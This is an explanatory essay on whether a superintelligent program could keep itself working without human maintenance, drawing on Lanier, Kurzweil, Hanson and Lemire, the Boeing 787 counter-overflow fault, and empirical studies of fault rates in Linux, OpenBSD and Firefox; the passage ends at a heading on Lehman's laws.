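# Can complex software keep itself working? The maintenance argument against a self-correcting superintelligent program

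## The argument from software maintenance

Large computer programs contain mistakes, and people keep the programs working by fixing those mistakes, adapting the programs to new machines and restarting them when they stop. The maintenance argument holds that software will always need people to do this, so a superintelligent program (a hypothetical AI system that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work) could not stay reliable by itself. An early version appears in Jaron Lanier's *One Half a Manifesto* (2000). Lanier, a computer scientist who pioneered virtual reality, wrote it for the website Edge to challenge colleagues who expected computers to overtake humanity around 2020.

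He thought they had confused the ideal computers of theory with real ones. Under Moore's law, computing speed for a given cost doubled about every year and a half, but software had not improved to match. In 2000, indexing the files on his laptop for searching ran overnight, though a much slower laptop had done the same kind of job in about an hour ten years earlier. Part of the reason was that many algorithms need far more than twice the time for a problem twice the size. Disk capacity had also grown faster than the speed of the connections to disks. But he put the most stress on what he called brittleness. Software "breaks before it bends", meaning that a small change or mismatch often stops it altogether rather than making it work a little worse.

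From this he forecast that if hardware improved for another twenty or thirty years and software stayed mediocre, maintaining computers would occupy almost every living person, on "a planet of helpdesks". The Los Angeles Times was still repeating the phrase ten years later, in *Jaron Lanier*. He also joked that a race of superintelligent robots about to consume humanity would probably be stopped by a Windows crash and have to beg people to reboot them. The helpdesk forecast was at least half serious, and so far it looks wrong, since most of the thirty years have passed and most people do other work. That counts against Lanier's guess about how many people software would need to maintain it, but not against the claim that it needs people at all.

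In the essay, Lanier asks whether software is unwieldy only because of human error or because of the nature of software itself. He thought no question about the future of mankind mattered more for anyone who gives the superintelligence scenarios any credit. If human error is to blame, a better engineer, possibly a machine, could write better software, but if the difficulty is intrinsic, a superintelligent engineer would face it too.

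Lanier leaned towards the second answer but offered only "metaphorical support" for it. He pointed out that evolution has always been very slow, perhaps because workable variations of a very complex system are hard to find. Living things and computers both have layers that change at different speeds, and in every example he knew, a layer that could change fast could not change very much. For example, germs adapt to new drugs quickly but would take a very long time to evolve into owls. So he doubted that a neural network running on Linux would grow until it could rewrite its own operating system.

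Lanier's remark about incentives is more direct. Planning ahead to make life easier for future programmers takes time, so programmers under pressure take shortcuts that make the code more brittle. He thought this might happen "even if non-human agents were writing the code". That seems right for any agent that is in a hurry and leaves the resulting problems to someone else, but less clearly right for a program that maintains its own code and has to deal with those problems itself.

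Lanier restated the case in Cato Unbound's *The Gory Antigora* (2006), writing that every program is mortal because it lasts only while the layers of software beneath it match it perfectly, and that large numbers of people must keep adjusting those layers. Eric S. Raymond, an advocate of open-source software, disagreed in Cato Unbound's *Reply to Lanier*, arguing that Lanier had mistaken the failings of Microsoft Windows for a trait of software in general. Raymond said that people who ran Linux or MacOS had far less trouble, and that making software robust was an engineering problem, though a rather difficult one. He drew on his own experience and that of his neighbours, which is reasonable evidence that the amount of trouble depends on design, but no evidence that good design eliminates it. Lanier conceded that a very fast takeoff becomes possible if somebody finds a way to get rid of brittleness.

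### A fault in the Boeing 787

Engineers distinguish a flaw in a system from the trouble it causes, and the Boeing 787 shows why. The airplane has four main generator control units, and the software in each contains a counter that runs for as long as the unit has power. After 248 days the counter overflows, or passes the largest number it can hold, and the unit goes into failsafe mode. (The regulator did not publish the counter's design, but the figure fits a common one. A signed 32-bit counter of hundredths of a second overflows after 2³¹ hundredths, which is 248.55 days.) If an airline had powered up all four units at the same time, they would all enter failsafe mode together, and the airplane would lose all its alternating-current power, whatever the phase of flight. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) described the problem in a directive in the Federal Register (2015) and warned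 that it could lead to loss of control of the airplane.

A *fault* is a flaw in a program, its design or its hardware, whether or not it has yet done harm. The 787's fault is a counter too small for the time it may have to run. A *failure* is a system not doing what it should, such as the loss of power. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, places an *error* between the two, which in this case is the overflowed value inside the unit. HPI's *Dependable Systems Course* (2014) calls a fault dormant until it produces an error, as the 787's was from the first day until the 248th.

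The chain can also continue upwards. Laprie's *Dependability and Resilience of Computing Systems* describes how the failure of one system causes a fault in the next, so a failed control unit becomes a fault in the airplane's electrical supply. Having four units would normally protect the airplane against the loss of one, but not against a flaw that all four share. When such a flaw makes them all fail, engineers call it a common-cause failure.

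Boeing found the fault in laboratory testing. The FAA ordered airlines to switch the power off completely at least every 120 days, which it estimated would take one hour and cost $85 for each of the 28 airplanes on the US register. More than three years later, the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) replaced that order with a requirement to install new software. Until then, the airplanes flew with a known fault, and mechanics had to switch the power off regularly to keep it from causing a failure.

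Most of the work that people do on software after its release is less dramatic. ISO's *Information technology — Software maintenance* (1999), an international standard, lists four kinds of maintenance, and ISO's *Software engineering — Software life cycle processes — Maintenance* (2021), the final draft of its latest edition, defines them as follows:

- Corrective maintenance repairs problems that somebody has discovered.
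- Preventive maintenance removes dormant faults before they cause trouble in live use. Boeing's new generator software belongs here, provided that no airplane in service ever reached the 248-day limit.
- Adaptive maintenance keeps a program usable when its surroundings change, for example after an upgrade to the operating system.
- Perfective maintenance improves a program's performance, its documentation or the ease of changing it later.

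The 2021 draft adds a fifth kind, additive maintenance, for new functions. It leaves out the daily operation of software, such as backup and recovery, though it counts running a help desk. The maintenance argument concerns all of this work, so from here on "maintenance" includes operation. For example, restarting a 787 changes no code, but without restarts the plane would eventually have lost power.

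The division matters because a perfect program would need no corrective or preventive work but would still need adaptive work whenever the world around it changed. The ISO committee wrote that all types of software require maintenance, whatever technology, technique or tool produced them. It wrote this to introduce a guide for managers and gave no evidence for it.

### The five premises

Neither of Lanier's essays sets the argument out step by step. Put in order, it has five premises.

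1. Large software contains faults, and work on it adds more.
2. Large software grows harder to change. As newer programs come to depend on an older one, a change to the older one disturbs all of them. Lanier called this lock-in, and the economist Robin Hanson makes a related claim about software rot.
3. Keeping large software running takes people. Lanier had helpdesks and patches in mind, and the engineer Bryan Cantrill has since argued the point from cases in his own work.
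4. No design method removes that need.
5. A superintelligent program would be software of this kind.

It follows that a superintelligent program could not stay reliable without people.

The first three premises describe experience and can be tested with evidence about existing systems. The other two are claims about methods and programs that nobody has yet produced. Decades of failed attempts to get rid of brittleness are some evidence that no design method will succeed. Lanier warned in 2006 that the problem yields many promising partial results that turn out to be useless. This is a good reason to be cautious about announcements, but it does not prove that the next method will fail too.

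The argument is weakest in assuming that people must do the maintenance. Faults and growing rigidity make maintenance necessary whoever does it, and people are part of the argument only because they do the work now. A superintelligent program is by definition better than people at nearly all intellectual work, and finding faults in code is intellectual work. David Wood (2010), in *AI, buggy software, and the Singularity*, addressed the objection that all software is buggy. In a comment under his post, he said he expected AIs to review their own source code and fix the bugs in it. Each repair would make the AI a little more capable and so able to find a harder bug, perhaps with a huge jump in intelligence in one afternoon.

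Wood's sequence works only if the repairs improve the program overall, which the first premise puts in doubt. If each repair adds, on average, as many faults as it removes, repairing faster does not reduce the number of faults. If it adds far fewer, a tireless repairer could remove faults that human teams never get to. More intelligence presumably lowers the number of new faults per repair, but how much is an empirical question, and neither Lanier nor Wood had data on it.

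Testing the conclusion also requires a standard for "reliable". Running continuously for 248 days is more than enough for an airplane control unit that mechanics can switch off between flights, but very little for a program that nobody will ever touch again.

### What would follow

Lanier's essay contains three conclusions, which are easy to run together because the same complaints about software seem to support them all.

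One conclusion is that nobody can build a superintelligent program. Lanier argued that someone would have to write the software that starts the process, and that humans had given "absolutely no evidence" that they could. This conclusion does not follow from the five premises, which describe what happens to a program in use. A program full of faults can still do its job. Wood similarly argued that defects alone do not prevent software from being intelligent, since the human brain also has many defects.

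Another possible conclusion is that such a program could not keep running without human attention. The Windows crash illustrates this. Lanier also considered it one of the likely outcomes for tiny self-reproducing robots, which would soon do new things but would depend on humans. If the five premises are true, they do support this conclusion.

The third claim is that such a program could not be dangerous. Lanier called the maddening features of computers "the best insurance our species has" for long-term survival. But the program's dependence on maintenance makes it safe only if it would break down before it did serious harm, or if its maintainers would notice what it was doing and stop helping. Neither assumption is about software. A program could do a great deal of harm in 248 days, and its maintainers might keep it running because they approve of what it does, don't understand it, or need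 their wages. Lanier wrote that humans would stay in control "for better or for worse", and he described the computer scientist Bill Joy's fear that malicious people would turn such machines on everybody else.

### Where the system ends

A self-correcting system can detect and repair its own faults without outside help. Whether a system qualifies depends on what counts as part of it. The 787's control unit alone was not self-correcting, but a larger system that included the airlines' mechanics, Boeing's programmers and the FAA found the fault, worked around it and eventually repaired it. Whether a superintelligent program is self-correcting also depends on where its boundary is drawn.

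| Boundary | What happens inside | What may still come from outside |
|---|---|---|
| The program alone | The program finds and repairs faults in its own code, weights or design | Other AI systems, human programmers and operators, machines, electricity |
| The program with AI maintainers | Separate AI systems also test, repair and operate it | People who replace broken machines and keep the power on |
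| The program, its AI maintainers and their hardware | Machines also make, install and power their own replacements | Raw materials, but no human labour |

Much of the disagreement comes from people defining the boundary of the software differently, so Wood and Lanier could both be right. In his comment, Wood had in mind a program reading its own source code, which is the narrowest boundary. Lanier, in 2006, denied that software exists as a free-standing entity at all and counted the people who maintain it as part of what makes it run.

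The choice of boundary also changes how much the maintenance argument would prove. At the narrowest boundary the argument may well succeed, but it would not show that the program needs people, because its maintainers could be other AI systems. At the widest boundary it is easy to show that the system depends on people today, since people build the chips and run the power stations, but that is more a fact about industry than about software. The claim that software in particular will always need people depends on whether the argument succeeds at the middle boundary, which has AI maintainers inside and human programmers and operators outside.

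### Kurzweil's reply

Lanier had attacked the forecasts of the inventor and writer Ray Kurzweil, who replied in *One Half of an Argument* (2001) that Lanier suffered from "engineer's pessimism". Kurzweil's colleague Lucas Hendrich used the phrase for someone so immersed in the difficulties of a current task that he misjudges where the field is heading. By Kurzweil's account, biochemists in 1985 who had just spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of the human genome doubted a plan to finish the rest in fifteen years because they failed to allow for exponential improvement.

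This may be a fair description of Lanier's state of mind, and it would explain his error if he made one, but it doesn't show that he did. The genome is also an awkward comparison, because sequencing speed could keep doubling, whereas Lanier complained that software quality could not.

Kurzweil responded that, by his estimate, productivity in software development doubled about every six years, while the price-performance of processors doubled about every year. He said teams of three or four were doing in a few months what had taken a dozen or more people a year or more 25 years earlier. These are one experienced developer's estimates of how quickly people produce software, not of how much upkeep it needs, and faster production could well mean more software to maintain.

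Kurzweil's better evidence is mission-critical software, whose failure could kill people or stop an essential service. Lanier had called it "essentially impossible" to get computers to do complex tasks in a reliable but modifiable way, without crashes or security breaches, though he allowed that people could approximate this at great expense. Kurzweil pointed to the programs that land airplanes and monitor patients in critical care, which run with very few breakdowns, and said he knew of no crash that automated landing software had caused. Even if this is only his recollection, it refutes the idea that complex software must break down often.

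But Lanier asked for software that is both reliable and modifiable, and Kurzweil's examples mainly concern reliability. Landing an airplane is a narrow task, and engineers can define success at it fairly exactly. Nobody has a comparable description of what a superintelligent program should do. The examples also don't show software maintaining itself. In the same industry, a manufacturer's laboratory found the fault in the 787's generator software, a regulator ordered a workaround, mechanics carried it out every few months, and programmers wrote the replacement. A low failure rate in such an industry depends on both the code and the people who look after it, and the rate alone isn't enough to tell how much each contributes.

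Kurzweil also argued that neural networks and other self-organising methods can make a system more complex without the brittleness of explicitly programmed logic. If so, experience with operating systems and word processors is a poor guide to how a superintelligent program built with such methods would age. A neural network still runs on conventional software and physical machines, though, and Kurzweil did not discuss who would maintain those.

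## Whether faults accumulate as software is repaired and changed

The first premise of the maintenance argument is that large software contains faults and that work on it adds more. This could mean that a large program always has some faults or, more seriously, that it gets steadily worse the longer people work on it. A program with a roughly constant number of faults can stay in use for decades with regular upkeep, but one that keeps getting worse will eventually fail too often to be worth running.

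### The arithmetic of repair

The best-known estimate of how often repairs go wrong comes from Frederick Brooks, who managed IBM's OS/360 operating system project. In *The Mythical Man-Month*, as quoted on the site SoftwareQuotes, he put the chance that fixing one defect introduces another at 20 to 50 percent. He gave two reasons. A subtle defect usually shows up in one place but often affects the whole system, so a programmer who makes the smallest possible change fixes the visible part and misses the rest. Also, the person making the repair is usually not the one who wrote the code, and is often a junior programmer or a trainee.

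The *repair-fault rate*, r, is the average number of new faults that one repair introduces. Brooks's range gives an r of 0.2 to 0.5 if each bad repair adds exactly one fault, and a higher r if some add several.

Suppose programmers repair all N faults in a program that nobody is otherwise changing, and each repair introduces r new faults on average. The first repairs leave rN new faults, the repairs of those leave r²N, and so on. If r is below 1, the total number of repairs is N + rN + r²N + … = N/(1 − r).

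| Repair-fault rate r | Repairs needed to clear 1,000 faults |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1,053 |
| 0.2 | 1,250 |
| 0.5 | 2,000 |
| 0.9 | 10,000 |
| 1 or more | The work never ends |

If each repair introduces r new faults on average, the number of faults stays the same when r = 1 and grows when r is above 1. Brooks described maintenance as "two steps forward and one step back", which corresponds to r = 0.5. At that rate, removing all the faults takes twice as many repairs as it would if repairs introduced none, but it can still be done.

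Real programs don't hold still for this. Programmers keep adding features and adapting the program to new surroundings, and that work brings faults of its own. Say that changes bring in λ new faults each month, and that programmers find and repair a share μ of all the faults present. If there are S faults, repairs remove μS of them in a month and put back rμS. The number stops moving when λ = μ(1 − r)S, so the stock of faults settles at

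S = λ/(μ(1 − r)).

If changes add 100 faults a month, the repair share is 5 percent and r = 0.2, the stock settles at 2,500 faults. At that level programmers make 125 repairs a month, while changes add 100 faults and bad repairs add 25. The stock rises towards 2,500 if the program starts with no faults and falls towards it if the program starts with 10,000, and the gap halves about every 17 months in both cases. The average fault lasts 20 months, so programmers eventually remove each one, but new faults keep the total at about 2,500.

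The repair-fault rate, r, matters less here than how many faults changes bring in or how fast faults are found. Perfect repairs (r = 0) would only lower the stock of faults from 2,500 to 2,000, while halving the number of faults that changes bring in, or finding faults twice as fast, would lower it to 1,250. The repair-fault rate dominates only when it is close to 1. At r = 0.9, the stock settles at 20,000.

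All this assumes, generously, that programmers repair a fixed *share* of the faults, so that a program with twice as many faults gets twice as many repairs. Suppose instead that the team can make at most 125 repairs a month. At r = 0.2, these remove a net 100 faults, which offsets the 100 that arrive each month. If arrivals rise to 110, the number of faults grows by 10 a month without limit. So a program can get steadily worse even when most repairs are good, if changes add faults faster than the team can remove them.

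Bai, She and colleagues (2026) report in *SoK* that automated tools now find suspected faults in the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, faster than maintainers can deal with them. This growing list of known faults doesn't show that the number of faults is growing, because many of them were in the kernel before anybody had the tools to find them.

### How often repairs go wrong

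Yin, Yuan and colleagues, in *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (2011), sampled post-release repairs to Linux, FreeBSD, OpenSolaris and a commercial operating system. At least 14.8 to 24.4 percent of the repairs were incorrect and had affected users. Concurrency faults, which depend on the timing of operations running at once, were the hardest to repair, and 39 percent of their repairs were incorrect. In 27 percent of the incorrect repairs, the developer had never worked on the files before, which fits Brooks's remark about who does the repairing.

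These figures do not quite measure r, because an incorrect repair may fail to remove the old fault instead of adding a new one. This makes little difference to the arithmetic, because either way the program has one more fault than it would have had after a correct repair. If each incorrect repair requires one further repair, clearing 1,000 faults takes about 1,320 repairs at the 24.4 percent rate and about 1,640 at the rate for concurrency faults.

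Other estimates are lower. The blog post *Incorrect bug fixes* (2011) reports that Capers Jones, who spent his career measuring software projects, estimated that roughly 7 percent of repairs contain a new defect, rising to over 20 percent in very complex and poorly structured programs. If he is right, r depends on the program as well as on the programmer. It could also rise gradually as a program is changed, since Meir Lehman's laws of software evolution hold that programs grow more complex as people change them.

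Bai and colleagues studied 6,946 repaired kernel faults found by syzbot, Google's automated testing system. At least 4.1 percent of the repairs corrected an earlier repair in the same collection, and at least 2.1 percent later needed correcting themselves. Both figures are lower bounds because they leave out bad repairs that nobody has noticed yet and those corrected outside the collection.

One of their cases shows how a sensible repair can go wrong. A programmer changed the networking code to keep a certain object in memory while the kernel closed a connection. Some connections have no such object, so the change introduced a fault for them, and a later repair made the step conditional. No test checked the rule that the first repair broke. The wider collection also supports Brooks's point about visible and hidden effects, since 10.3 percent of repairs were outside the directory where the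 crash occurred. Those repairs took a median of 55 days, compared with 33 for the rest.

*Unveiling Security Weaknesses in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) cites a more alarming figure from an earlier analysis of JavaScript projects, in which repairs of security faults had introduced new ones in 90 percent of the projects. This is a share of projects, not of repairs. A project with 500 repairs is counted even if only one of them introduced a new fault, so the figure is compatible with almost any value of r.

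None of these measurements comes near 1, but they all miss faults that nobody has found. In August 2006 a kernel developer repaired a deadlock, a state in which parts of a program wait for each other forever. His repair introduced a memory leak that nobody fixed until August 2025, so for 19 years any count of bad repairs would have left this repair out. Qu (2026), in *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20*, explains that triggering the leak took about 20 minutes of repeatedly running one particular test.

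So the true r is higher than the measured one, by an unknown amount. If the measured rate is 0.2, the true rate could reach 1 only if four new faults stayed hidden for every one found. Counting bad repairs cannot rule this out. But if it were true, programs under constant repair should be getting worse, and there is evidence on whether they are.

### Repairs that do more harm than good

Counting faults treats them all alike, but users care about failures, and some faults cause failures far more often than others. As an invented example, suppose a fault makes a machine fail once in 1,000 years, and repairing it has a 10 percent chance of adding a fault that makes the machine fail once a year. The repair prevents 0.001 failures per machine per year but adds 0.1 on average, a hundred times as many. Failures therefore become more frequent even though the number of faults falls, since r is only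 0.1.

The damage need not last, because somebody soon notices a fault that strikes once a year on each of thousands of machines. If programmers remove it within a month, the original repair has caused about 0.008 failures per machine, and it takes roughly eight years to prevent as many. Linux offers some support for this more hopeful view. A *regression* is a fault that stops a working feature from working, and *An Empirical Study of Regression Bug Chains in Linux*, by Xiao, Zheng and colleagues, describes chains in which the repair of one regression causes the next. But *Fast Fixes and Faulty Drivers* (2024) reports that developers took less than a month on average to repair the kernel regressions that they tracked between 2021 and 2024.

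Even so, most of the benefit of repair must come from fixing the few faults that cause frequent failures, and users run into those early. Later repairs remove rarer faults at much the same risk, so owners of a stable system have a reason to leave it alone until something goes wrong. People who maintain separate versions of Linux face this choice whenever they decide which repairs to copy from the main version. *An Investigation of Patch Porting Practices of the Linux Kernel Ecosystem* (2024) found that versions that take more repairs also tend to inherit more faulty ones.

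The case for leaving rare faults alone weakens when a program runs on very many machines. A failure that occurs once in 1,000 years on each machine happens about once a day across 365,000 machines. The case fails for a *vulnerability*, a fault that an attacker can exploit, because the attacker can trigger it on purpose, however rarely it would occur by chance.

### Whether old code gets safer

Vulnerabilities are the faults with the best public records, so most of the evidence on ageing software concerns them. In an early study, *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla could not rule out that people keep finding vulnerabilities in a given program at the same rate for years. If they do, finding and patching them does not noticeably reduce the number that remain.

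Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine* (2006), tested whether faults accumulate in OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers had long put security first. They traced 140 vulnerabilities reported between May 1998 and November 2005 to the versions that introduced them. Of these, 87 had been in the code since the start of the study. Reports of these old vulnerabilities fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second, a drop too large to attribute to chance. Using a statistical model of the reports, they estimated that about two thirds of all the vulnerabilities present at the start had been found by the end.

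Fewer reports could just mean that fewer people were looking, and Ozment and Schechter had no data on search effort. The old vulnerabilities also exclude any that a later repair introduced, so a fault added by a bad fix in 2001 would not be counted among them. Their decline is encouraging because it shows that old faults run out, but it doesn't show how many new ones the repairs introduced.

In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD record to 2020, with 263 vulnerabilities, and added 1,630 from nine years of the web browser Firefox. For each release, they divided the number of vulnerabilities it contained, including those discovered later, by the number of lines of code. In OpenBSD this density fell with almost every release over 22 years, and Firefox showed a similar pattern. Since the totals include vulnerabilities introduced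 by repairs, this is fairly direct evidence against the idea that software steadily deteriorates as it is changed.

This evidence has two weaknesses. The latest releases look better than they are, because some of their vulnerabilities have not been found yet. This matters less for the earlier part of the OpenBSD record, though a tenth of its known vulnerabilities lasted more than seven years. Vulnerability density can also fall without the number of vulnerabilities falling. If a program doubles in size while its density halves, it has as many vulnerabilities as before.

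The density of vulnerabilities in newly written code rose and fell without any trend, so the developers were apparently not getting better at avoiding mistakes. The improvement came from continued repairs to old code, which made up most of each release. In the formula, this means the improvement came mainly from μ, while λ was not falling much.

A software project can lower λ without better programmers. OpenBSD and Firefox are mostly written in C and C++, which leave memory management to the programmer, and the two teams made similar memory mistakes. Bai and colleagues attribute roughly 70 percent of serious vulnerabilities in large C and C++ programs to memory errors. Languages that automatically check memory use prevent many of these errors, so new code written in them should introduce fewer vulnerabilities even if the programmers are no more careful.

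### How long faults survive

A fault's lifetime runs from the release or change that introduced it to its repair. The published figures vary a good deal.

GitHub, which hosts a large share of the world's open-source software, gave one of the longest estimates of how long faults go undetected in its *2020 State of the Octoverse* (2021). A vulnerability in its data typically went undetected for 218 weeks, and developers then took 4.4 weeks to produce a fix. GitHub warned that the 218-week figure was probably too long, because its method counted every version that a vulnerability might have affected. Still, the gap is so wide that finding the fault must have taken most of the time.

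| Software | Faults covered | Lifetime | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBSD | Vulnerabilities already present in 1998 | Median of at least 2.6 years | Ozment and Schechter |
| OpenBSD | Vulnerabilities, 1998–2020 | Median of 1.3 years | Shi and colleagues |
| Firefox | Vulnerabilities, 2011–2020 | Median of 0.8 years | Shi and colleagues |
| Linux kernel | Faults of all kinds, 2005–2025 | Median of 0.7 years, mean of 2.1 years | Qu |

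The two OpenBSD figures differ partly because of how the researchers dated the vulnerabilities. When Ozment and Schechter could not tell which version had introduced a vulnerability, they used the earliest possible date, whereas the median of 1.3 years is based on the latest. Introduction dates are also uncertain for the Linux kernel. In *Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades*, Przymus, Weiner and colleagues (2026) studied 6,464 entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities and treated their introduction dates as approximations.

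The mean fault lifetime in the kernel is three times the median because a minority of faults last much longer than the rest. Qu found that 13.5 percent of 125,183 faults survived more than five years and 4.2 percent more than ten. The oldest lasted 20.7 years. Race conditions, in which the outcome depends on which of two operations happens first, lasted 5.1 years on average.

Qu also reports a dramatic improvement in how quickly developers find faults. They found none of the faults that entered the kernel in 2010 within a year, but 69 percent of those that entered in 2022. The 2010 figure is almost certainly an artefact, because the analysis depends on a note that developers attach to a repair to identify the change that caused the fault. Developers only began recording this in 2013, as Shape of Code's *Lifetime of coding mistakes in the Linux kernel* (2025) points out, so a fault from 2010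 repaired within a year would usually have left no such record.

The rise from 31 percent for faults from 2014 to 69 percent for faults from 2022 is better evidence, but it probably overstates the improvement too, because both figures are shares of the faults found so far. Each fault from 2022 that is found in 2030 will slightly lower the 69 percent. Some of the improvement is probably real, since automated testing of the kernel expanded over those years.

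Shape of Code followed 53 kernel releases and counted the repairs to the faults that each had introduced. On average, 42 percent of the repairs came within 200 days of the release. After that, repairs continued but became less frequent. The total grew roughly as the cube root of time, so doubling it took about eight times as long. If every fault had the same chance of discovery each month, as the formula for the settled stock assumes, the total would level off much sooner. In practice, the faults that are easy to trigger are found first, and the rest appear only under unusual conditions.

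The true number of faults in a large program may therefore gradually rise even as the program becomes more reliable. Each release could leave behind some faults that almost never cause a failure, and these could accumulate for decades unless somebody deletes the code that contains them. Nobody can count these faults, so the evidence does not settle whether this happens.

Repairing a fault in the main version of a program doesn't remove it from every copy. Kernel developers support several older versions for users who don't want to upgrade, and Przymus and colleagues found that repairs reach the newer versions sooner, while the older ones retain unresolved vulnerabilities. So the main version can improve year after year while many machines still run versions with unrepaired faults.

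### Which version of the premise survives

The claim that software is "never free of faults" holds, at least for large programs that people keep changing. OpenBSD's developers audited their code and prioritized security for decades, yet people were still finding vulnerabilities in it that were years old. The arithmetic does not rule out a program with no faults, but reaching one would require changes that introduce no faults, or an end to changes followed by a very long wait.

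OpenBSD and Firefox both improved by the best measure available, so software does not get steadily worse as a general rule. A particular program still can if changes outpace repairs or if its structure becomes so tangled that r approaches 1. Maintainers can influence both conditions, so decline is a risk they can manage.

Wood's self-repairing AI needs an r below 1 to make progress. Human programmers appear to stay well below that, often in code they have never seen before, so a program that was no better at repairs could still make progress. It would also have to find the faults, which seems to be slower than repairing them, but AI systems that search for vulnerabilities might speed this up.

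But every improvement in these records happened while people were repairing the software. If repairs stop and changes continue, μ is zero and the stock of faults grows by λ every month.

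## Whether old software becomes too hard to change

*Does Code Decay?* (Eick, Graves and colleagues, 2001) uses the software of a large telephone switch to show that code can be correct and still be very difficult to adapt. The switch's designers assumed that each customer's phone stays in one place. This was true for years, and much of the software relied on it. Then customers wanted wireless phones, which move from one cell site to another, and programmers had to work against the assumption wherever it appeared.

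The second premise of the maintenance argument is that large software becomes *rigid*, meaning that it gets harder to change as more comes to depend on its existing design. People often confuse rigidity with having many faults. *Predicting Fault Incidence Using Software Change History*, by Graves, Karr and colleagues, defines aged code as code whose structure makes it unnecessarily difficult to understand or change, but measures ageing by counting faults. Software can have fewer faults even as it becomes more rigid. In one of the statistical models that Eick and colleagues report, switch code a year older than otherwise similar code had about a third fewer faults, yet they also found signs that the system was becoming harder to change.

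### Two causes of ageing

In *Software Aging* (1994), the software engineer David Parnas argued that one way software can age is that its owners fail to keep up with what users need, which he called "lack of movement". He accepted that a program that is correct today will still be correct in 100 years, but said it can age anyway. A program he wrote in 1960 would still do its job perfectly if he could find a Bendix computer to run it on, but nobody would want to use it.

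His other cause is "ignorant surgery", changes made by people who don't understand the original design. Each change adds an exception to the design's rules, so the next programmer has to know both the rules and the exceptions. After enough of these changes, neither the original designers nor the people who made the changes understand the program.

Owners have to change a program to keep it from falling behind, but each change risks making the next one harder. A better maintainer would help a lot with what Parnas called "ignorant surgery", changes made by people who don't understand the program's design. A maintainer that could keep the whole program in mind, along with the reasons for each design decision, would break fewer of the program's rules. But Parnas complained that programmers seldom record those reasons in a useful form.

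Lack of foresight is harder to fix. Designers can make a decision easy to change by confining it to a small part of the program, a technique called information hiding. But they can't make everything equally easy to change, so they have to guess which decisions will need changing, and some guesses will be wrong. Parnas concluded that software ageing is inevitable even if people take every reasonable precaution. A superintelligent designer would presumably guess better, but it couldn't foresee everything.

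When software is hard to change, repairs can also introduce new faults. Parnas wrote that even in the industry's early years, observers documented systems in which each correction introduced more than one new error on average, so r in the repair arithmetic was above 1. Often the owners could only abandon the program or stop repairing it. He named no systems and gave no figures, and the measured rates for operating systems are far lower.

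### How a decision becomes hard to change

Robin Hanson hypothesizes that systems that adapt to one context tend to become more fragile and harder to adapt to another. He sees this in brains, species, cells and product designs as well as in software. In *Why Does Software Rot?*, he divides a system into *content*, which people can easily add or change without changing the rest, and *architecture*, which is everything else, though he allows that the difference is one of degree. The bigger the architecture and the more content people have fitted to it, the harder it is to change.

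Suppose a program records times in whole seconds, and 10 of its components rely on this. A new use requires milliseconds. If each component takes a day to convert, one programmer can finish in two working weeks. If each conversion has a 1 percent chance of going wrong, the chance that all 10 go right is about 90 percent.

Suppose the program has grown until 1,000 components rely on whole seconds. The same conversion takes 1,000 working days, or about four years, and the programmer should expect about ten mistakes. The chance of making none is less than 1 in 20,000. Components also pass times to each other, so during the changeover those that already work in milliseconds will misread times from the rest unless somebody writes temporary code to translate. The change is this hard even though the original decision was reasonable and the program has no faults. In Hanson's terms, whole seconds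 were close to content when ten components relied on them, and they became architecture as more components came to rely on them.

Information hiding would have avoided most of this work. If every component gets the time from a single clock component, programmers can change how the clock stores time without changing anything else, whether 10 or 1,000 components use it. But those components still rely on the format in which the clock returns the time, so good design makes the architecture smaller without eliminating it. If the clock returns whole seconds, programmers can easily add a second format in milliseconds and leave the first alone, but maintainers then have to keep the two consistent.

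### Linux as a counterexample

In *Would an artificial intelligence "grow old"?* (2015), the computer scientist Daniel Lemire argued that the history of software contradicted Hanson. He pointed to Linux and to Apache, a widely used web server whose name is a pun on "a patched server". Linus Torvalds wrote the Linux kernel for one kind of personal computer, and after years of heavy revision it ran much of the internet and formed the basis of Android phones. Lemire called the modern version thousands of times more flexible than the original. If old software became inflexible, he argued, every start-up would have to rewrite its database and web server before using them.

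He gave several reasons why revising software need not damage it. A large program consists of modules with separate jobs, so when a phone makes no sound, a programmer can look in the sound driver, which may have only a few thousand lines, and ignore millions of others. Abstraction lets someone writing a music player ignore how the sound chip works. Automated tests and version control help programmers notice when a change breaks something and undo it. These methods let more than 14,000 people contribute to a kernel of over 20 million lines, even though none of them could remember that much code.

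Lemire concluded that software developed aggressively for many years is more likely to be robust and flexible. But he also wrote that the best projects attract the most updates, which weakens his inference. People may have revised Linux so much because it was easy to revise from the start. Programs that became too rigid lost their users, and nobody cites them as examples of old software.

Hanson replied almost a year later that Lemire's examples seem to have grown large and old *because* they kept their core architecture. An architecture that suits a stable problem can last a long time, since starting a competitor from scratch is too much trouble. When a new environment needs a different architecture, people mostly have to start again. Lemire had explained this partly by saying that young programmers prefer writing code to reading it, but Hanson thought people start again far too often for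 Lemire's explanation to account for it.

Both men used the Oracle database as an example, and they largely agreed on the facts. Lemire said that the product had not got worse, but that some companies were replacing it because it was not designed to run on thousands of servers. Hanson took this as a sign that its architecture no longer fitted. But an architecture can be wrong for a new environment without having become more rigid. The example would support Hanson's hypothesis only if Oracle had been easier to adapt to such servers when it was young, and neither man gave evidence about that.

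Hanson's reply also risks becoming impossible to refute. If architecture is by definition whatever is hard to change, then any part that somebody changes successfully turns out to have been content. Godfrey and Tu's *Evolution in Open Source Software* (2000) describes an example from Linux. In early 1995, as developers added support for three more families of processor, they moved the code specific to Intel's 386 processor out of the main kernel and into its own directory. The move made the choice of processor, which would previously have looked like architecture, look like content.

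Researchers could test the hypothesis by listing architectural decisions in advance and measuring how much work it takes to change them as the software ages. The 1995 move is only weak evidence against Hanson because the kernel was still small. It had about 165,000 lines at its first official release in March 1994, compared with more than two million by January 2000, and he would predict that the same move would have taken much more work by then. Lemire asked for a similar test. He wrote that if revision damages software, people should be able to measure a program's "software age", and heavily revised programs should age faster than rarely revised ones.

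### Lehman's laws

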